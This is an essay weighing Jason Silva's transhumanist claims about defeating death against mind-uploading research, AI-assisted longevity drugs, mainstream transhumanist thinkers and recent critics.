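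Extending a mind does not make it last longer. Otto's notebook may exist for another century after he dies. On Clark and Chalmers's view it was once part of his mind, but nobody would say that part of Otto had survived.

More than a million people have cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, and well over 100,000 have electrodes deep in the brain that calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Brain–computer interfaces that read a person's intentions are much rarer. Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026, and the total for all companies and laboratories was probably in the low hundreds at most.

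Nearly all of these people are paralysed, and they use the implants to move a cursor, type or control a robotic arm. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a man with ALS whose implant turned his attempts to speak into an artificial voice almost instantly. Listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of the words, compared with 4 per cent of his unaided speech.

These results are remarkable, and Silva's 50-year timeframe runs until 2063. But the devices restore lost abilities, and recording from some of the cells that control speech is a much smaller task than supplying a brain with an entire artificial world. The devices also depend on a living brain, and merging with machines could defeat death only if a person could eventually survive without the biological part.

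### Mind uploading

In 2014, Silva expected that minds would move into computers and that humanity would then vanish from view. His idea is much like the futurist John Smart's suggestion that advanced civilisations shrink into ever denser computers until nobody outside can see them.

The neuroscientist David Eagleman explains the reasoning in Big Think's video *Mind uploading*, which also features Silva. If a mind depends on the operations a brain carries out and not on what the brain is made of, anything that carries out the same operations should have the same mind. Eagleman says a machine made of beer cans and tennis balls would work. To upload someone, engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to record every cell and connection, build a working model of each, and run the whole model on a computer.

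Maps of brain wiring are improving quickly but remain very small. In October 2024 an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

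A wiring diagram alone is also not enough to recreate a mind. Researchers published a map of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later they still could not reproduce the worm's full behaviour from it, partly because the map did not record how strongly each connection acted or how chemicals in the worm altered it. Eagleman thinks that a simulated human brain is between 50 and 500 years away. If it takes 50 years, a young child alive today might benefit, but Silva, who was born in 1982, probably would not. In the same video, the writer Michael Shermer asks why the promised date always seems to fall within the speaker's own lifetime.

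The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff objects that every simulation leaves something out, just as a recording can't capture everything about a night in a jazz club. He may be right, but recordings keep getting better, and people already survive strokes that destroy far more than a good simulation might miss.

A harder objection is that even a perfect copy would not keep the original person alive. Suppose a scanner records a woman's brain without harming her, and a computer starts running the result. The program remembers her childhood and claims to be her, but she is still sitting in the chair. If she dies the next day, the program's survival does not save her. If the scan destroyed her brain instead, she would still die, but she would not be there afterward to contradict the program.

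Some philosophers resist this. Chalmers has discussed replacing neurons one at a time with artificial ones, so that the person stays awake throughout and two people never exist at once. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories and character, and that whether the later person is strictly the same one matters less than it seems. On his view, a good copy might be about as good as ordinary survival.

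Nobody has settled whether a copy of a person would be the same person, and no experiment seems able to, because the copy would report that the process had worked whether or not it had. The question is urgent for Silva, who said in 2014 that he could not accept his parents' deaths. A copy might well comfort a grieving son. But he had rejected art because "you still die", and on the ordinary view of what a person is, someone who leaves a copy behind still dies.

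### What AI has added

AI is supposed to speed all of this up. Friend reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, speculated that AI could double the human lifespan in "five to ten years". The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis then began quoting this as confirmation that much longer lives were near. Friend points out that Amodei had hedged the forecast and is an expert in AI, not medicine.

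AI has so far contributed mostly at the beginning of the process. In August 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences reported that they had used a specialised language model to redesign two of Yamanaka's reprogramming proteins. In laboratory dishes, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain reprogramming markers as the natural ones. Life Biosciences is testing the natural forms of both proteins, along with a third, in people's eyes.

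One drug, rentosertib, has gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, which is meant to treat a lung-scarring disease that mostly affects older people. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The groups were small, and a treatment for one disease of old age may have no effect on ageing in general.

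AI can speed up the search for a drug much more easily than it can speed up testing whether the drug extends life, which could take 30 years. Researchers hope to avoid that wait by measuring biological age from blood or DNA, but they would first have to show that lowering a person's measured age makes them live longer.

### What Silva promises now

Silva now says much less about death. In November 2026 the home page of his website, *Humanizing the future*, advertised talks on AI, awe and responsibility, with no promise to cure ageing. It advised audiences to "Use AI as a cognitive partner, not a replacement self", which contrasts with his earlier expectation that minds would move into computers. It said of his message as a whole, "This is not prediction."

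His recent appearances have had similar themes. Mozilla Festival's *Awe as an Antidote to the Grid with Jason Silva* (2025) describes a talk about escaping algorithms, cycling through cities and using AI to make self-portraits of his emotions. In August 2026 he discussed his book *The Ecstatic States of America* with Reason, an American libertarian magazine, which says the book "fuses AI and psychedelics". The interview's eight chapter headings cover drugs, robots, Venezuela and progress. None mentions ageing or death, though the hour-long conversation may still have touched on them.

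Silva's emphasis has moved to creativity and awe, but that doesn't mean he has changed his mind, and he seems never to have publicly withdrawn his earlier promises. He still offers a talk called "The Psychedelic Transhumanist", but it is about expanding the mind. Event organisers may prefer a speaker who doesn't discuss mortality, although Silva already had corporate sponsors in 2013, when he was telling interviewers that ageing was about to be cured.

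## How his vision compares with mainstream transhumanism

In his 2015 video for Big Think, Silva defines transhumanism as the use of technology to transcend human limitations. Most transhumanists would accept this definition but hesitate over his conclusion that "to be human is to be transhuman", because they use the word for a change that has hardly begun.

Max More, the British-born philosopher who gave the modern movement its name in 1990, defined it as a group of life philosophies that seek to take intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations" through science and technology. More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, also quotes a later definition from a transhumanist FAQ, which includes eliminating ageing and making the means to do so widely available. The movement's closest thing to a creed is *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues,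 1998), a list of eight points by 22 people, including More and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. They look forward to "overcoming aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth".

Like More and Bostrom, Silva thinks that ageing is a problem to solve, that people may change their bodies to solve it, and that much of the supposed wisdom about death is rationalisation.

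Bostrom's best-known treatment of that last point is *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), in which a giant dragon demands thousands of human victims every day. People try to kill it, fail, and gradually persuade themselves that the arrangement is for the best. In a speech that Singularity Weblog's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant [by Nick Bostrom]* quotes, one of them declares that human nature is "truly and nobly fulfilled only by being eaten by it". Engineers eventually build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king grieves for everyone who died because the work started so late.

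The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for ageing. In the moral he attached to the story, which appears in 33rd Square's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2013), he grants that acceptance made sense while nobody could do anything about growing old. Now that researchers can see directions worth trying, he calls stories that counsel acceptance "fatal barriers to urgently needed action". Silva makes the same complaint with his jibe about "verbal valium". But Bostrom is asking for research and says plainly that effective treatments do not yet exist, whereas Silva tends to talk as if they were almost ready.

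### What he takes from Kurzweil

Most of Silva's confidence comes from Ray Kurzweil. He takes from Kurzweil the description of biology as software, the faith in exponential progress and the explanation of why people doubt it. Like Kurzweil, he expects people to merge with their machines. His prediction in an interview with The New Republic that people would end up "living in a world that is all mind" is close to the last stage of Kurzweil's history of the universe, in which intelligence spreads through matter everywhere.

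Kurzweil expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. Silva leaves out the dates and has called the singularity "an epic metaphor", so his version can't be checked the way Kurzweil's forecasts can.

On this point Silva may look closer to the mainstream than Kurzweil. More says that no specific prediction is essential to transhumanism, which concerns goals rather than schedules, and Bostrom (2005) reports in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that transhumanists disagree about whether any sudden leap will come. But Silva keeps the excitement that More gives up along with the prediction. He also makes forecasts, including "We're going to cure aging!" and his claim that people will have devices in their brains within 50 years. If the singularity is only a metaphor for how fast change feels, it gives no reason to expect either.

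Forecasters who give dates can at least be shown to be wrong. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He was too early, though perhaps not by much.

### Dread, welfare and choice

Silva starts from the terror of death, whereas More rejects the common claim that transhumanists must be terrified of it. More writes that death "is nothing", "simply the end of experience", but he considers it extremely undesirable because it stops people from experiencing, creating and exploring.

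It matters which of them is right about what motivates people, because few people say they want to live forever. The writer David Ewing Duncan asked about 30,000 people at his talks how long they would like to live, and let them imagine breakthroughs against ageing. According to Linden, in *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, around 60 per cent chose 80 years, 30 per cent chose 120, and fewer than 1 per cent chose forever. People who attend talks on biotechnology are not a random sample, but a 2013 Pew survey similarly found that only 4 per cent of Americans wanted to live past 120.

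These answers are surprising if, as Silva thinks, people are consumed by dread of death. He could reply, as Ernest Becker argued, that people hide the fear from themselves. That may be right, but then both calm and panicked answers would confirm the theory, so no survey could count against it.

More's argument avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to fear death. It lets people choose whether to live 80 years or try for 500. Baily and colleagues favour "wide personal choice" about life extension and other enhancements, and Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Manifesto* adds a right never to be coerced into enhancement. Baily and colleagues also care about the well-being of animals and any future artificial minds, a concern that would be hard to derive from one's own fear of dying.

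Silva and Bostrom differ in emphasis, since Bostrom also appeals to grief. In his "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", a small boy whose grandmother was eaten by the dragon is among those who speak out against it. Other transhumanists would probably recognise Silva's wish to keep his parents alive more readily than any other part of his case.

### An old habit or a break with the past

Bostrom begins his history of transhumanism much as Silva might. He writes that the desire to acquire new capacities is "as ancient as our species itself" and traces it from Gilgamesh's search for a herb of immortality to Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira and wake up a century later.

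Bostrom, though, thinks only the wish is old, and he expects its fulfilment to be something new. In another essay he calls human nature a "half-baked beginning" that people can learn to remould. More goes further: he thinks nobody owes human nature any allegiance, and that people who apply technology to themselves boldly enough could become "no longer accurately described as human". Silva sounds more like the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" decades before More did, to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

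Silva's version is easier to promote because it already includes anyone with a phone. The futurist FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, had earlier taken a similar view, counting plastic surgery, constant travel and heavy use of telecommunications as signs that a person was becoming posthuman. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever satisfactorily explained why a person with a nose job who spends a lot of time on jet planes should be closer to posthumanity than everyone else. The same objection could be made to Silva's view of phone users.

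Silva's vision depends on a break with the past as much as More's does, since no earlier tool has stopped its owner from ageing. He stresses continuity with the past to reassure people, but when he wants to thrill them, as in his talk "We Are The Gods Now", he emphasises the break.

### If tools are natural, is every enhancement welcome?

Silva said in a New Republic interview that there is no real dichotomy between nature and technology. This is a good reply to people who object to enhancement because it is unnatural, since anyone who accepts glasses, vaccines and pacemakers needs another reason to refuse a gene therapy.

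People make nerve gas and also make laws against it, so if everything they do with technology is natural, the word "natural" can't tell them which things to do. The word is also awkward for Silva because ageing is natural, and he argues that people should stop putting up with it. Max More avoids the problem by arguing from harm. He wants technology to overcome qualities that are "'natural' but harmful", so he has to show the harm in each case.

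Other questions then matter again, including whether the treatment works, whether a person can stop or reverse it, and who else bears the risk. Unlike spectacles, which the wearer can take off, a change to an embryo's genes can pass to descendants who never agreed to it.

Silva calls psychedelic drugs "psychic amplifiers" and wants people to take them only in controlled settings. He compares them with an aeroplane, which he would not want just anyone to fly. In the same conversation, he announced that biology was about to become software, but he did not ask who would be qualified to program it.

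### The risks he waved away

The Transhumanist Declaration gives risk a prominent place. It says humanity could realistically lose most or all of what it values, warns that "not all change is progress", and calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Bostrom made these risks his main subject, most famously in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how advanced AI could escape human control.

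In 2013 an interviewer for The New Republic raised several concerns with Silva. His reply to people who say that new technologies are only for the rich was "yeah, just like cellphones". He said that everyone in Africa had better communications technology than the US president had 25 years earlier. Peter Diamandis was making a very similar claim at the time. "Everyone" was an exaggeration, but phones did spread remarkably fast, and some medicines spread in the same way once their patents expire.

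Some technologies do not fall in price as phones have. Some gene therapies already on sale cost more than two million dollars per patient, partly because companies make them for few people and doctors must deliver them in specialised hospitals. Waiting ten years for a cheap treatment for ageing is also more serious than waiting ten years for a cheap phone, because the person may die in the meantime. Bostrom describes the transhumanist agenda as making enhancement "safely available to all persons", and notes that "democratic transhumanists" such as James Hughes want governments to ensure this. Silva has the same aim but relies on falling prices to achieve it.

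The interviewer also suggested that the internet had become a tool of surveillance. Silva called technology "a double-edged sword", then cited Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has declined and blamed pessimism on "overactive amygdalas" (the amygdala is a part of the brain involved in fear). Evidence about violence doesn't address surveillance. Transhumanists also resent arguments like the one about amygdalas when critics use them against transhumanism. Bostrom mentions writers who explain the movement as a cover for immaturity and social failure, and Silva has been told that his own project is a denial of death. If explaining Silva's motives doesn't refute his views, then blaming pessimism on the amygdala doesn't refute concerns about surveillance.

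He was similarly relaxed in this period about machines taking people's jobs. In 2013 he said that technology would carry society beyond capitalism and that "people would be liberated", but he did not say who would own the machines or how people would pay the rent in the meantime. He dismissed fears of water shortage because "we live on a water planet", which is true but leaves out the cost of desalination.

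Silva's optimism has a history within the movement. More recalls that early transhumanists tended to emphasize the benefits because they were arguing against a culture that thought their ideas absurd, and that they paid more attention to the dangers once the ideas seemed plausible. He also warns that constant talk of catastrophe can make it look inevitable. Silva still spoke like the early transhumanists in 2013, when Bostrom was finishing a book about how AI might go wrong.

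### Recent critics and defenders

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in cosmology (not the Becker who wrote *The Denial of Death*), attacked the wider movement in *More Everything Forever* (2025). His main targets are technology billionaires who promise colonies on Mars, godlike AI and uploaded minds. Silva does not build rockets or train AI models, so the long passages on Martian soil and concentrated wealth mostly do not apply to him, although technology companies do hire him to speak.

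The argument about exponential growth does apply to Silva. In StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, Becker says that the one law about exponential trends is that they end. He says Moore's law held because chip companies chose to keep spending more and more to sustain it, and that it stopped when transistors approached the size of atoms. When a host asked whether vaccines and longer lives had already made people transhuman, Becker agreed that technology had greatly improved life and asked whether the trend would "continue indefinitely". The same question applies to Silva's video, which treats a long record of success as proof of what comes next.

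Becker also calls the idea of a godlike AI incoherent, which now looks overconfident given how quickly AI has improved since his book came out. He is milder on ageing, and told StarTalk that some biotechnology might radically extend human life, which is what Silva cares about most.

In an angry review, *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself by saying that superintelligent AI is impossible and then demanding regulation to prevent it. The accusation is less damaging than it sounds, because a government may reasonably object when a company wastes electricity, misleads investors or gathers political power while pursuing something it will never build.

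Ćirković makes a better point about Becker's statement that "Technology can't heal the world." Following the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, he treats technology as everything people use to deal with the material world, so social remedies count as technology too. This definition would make Silva's claim that people have always been technological defensible but much less interesting, because taxes and public libraries would then be as transhuman as brain implants. Ćirković's definition of transhumanism is just as broad, since it requires only the belief that knowledge can improve the human condition.

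Another reason he is a doubtful ally for Silva is that he considers the study of existential risk the foundation of any serious thinking about the future, since humanity has no future if it goes extinct. He complains of "doomsterism" about AI and would presumably enjoy Silva's enthusiasm, but he would not let anyone dismiss a risk by attributing fear of it to the amygdala.

In *Technology defeating death*, the philosopher Simona Chiodo (2026) examines how researchers and wealthy enthusiasts have turned death from a metaphysical question into an engineering problem, as Silva, following Harrington, wanted. She accepts his premise that people have a built-in drive to transcend themselves. But she argues that they can also do so as they grow old, by slowing down, judging their earlier choices from a distance, depending on others and making room for the young. On her account, that drive doesn't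 require anyone to defeat death.

This argument succeeds as an answer to his slogan but is weaker as a reason to turn down a treatment. Many people never get the reflective old age she describes because they die first or develop dementia. Those who value ageing could still choose it if treatments existed, provided others did not press them to stay young.

Chiodo has a stronger argument about numbers. If nobody died of old age, the old would become by far the majority and might hold on to power. She imagines a university run by them as a "gerontocratic nightmare". Appealing to personal choice doesn't answer this, because the young would live with the results of other people's choices. She also wonders, when longevity groups promise treatments "accessible to all", how much of this is marketing. The same doubt applies to Silva's cellphone example. Her worry that people will hand their judgement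 to self-tracking devices fits Bryan Johnson, who takes a hundred pills a day, better than Silva, who has never shown much interest in such regimens.

She also mentions the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that an endless life would become boring and meaningless, as it does for Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has lived for 342 years. Williams's argument weakens Silva's case when Silva promises immortality. It applies less to a cure for ageing, since a person who did not age could still decline further treatment.

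Ingemar Patrick Linden, who taught philosophy at New York University, gives the best support for Silva's view. He calls the acceptance of death the "Wise View", traces it from Socrates and the Stoics to *Harry Potter*, and argues that it is false. Unless there is an afterlife, he says, death is "simply awful". Like Bostrom, he thinks accepting death holds back research on ageing, though neither measures how much.

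Linden disagrees with Silva about why people accept death. When Linden's students said they were content with an ordinary lifespan, he at first assumed they were pretending in order to comfort themselves, which is roughly what Silva would say. After pressing people on it, he decided that they meant it and had absorbed a mistaken view from their culture. This explanation is a more useful starting point for persuasion, because one can argue with a mistaken view, whereas telling people they are repressing their terror dismisses their reasons. Linden's argument also depends much less on technology than Silva's does. He writes that it matters whether people die at 90 or at 150, and someone can agree with that without believing that anyone will live forever.
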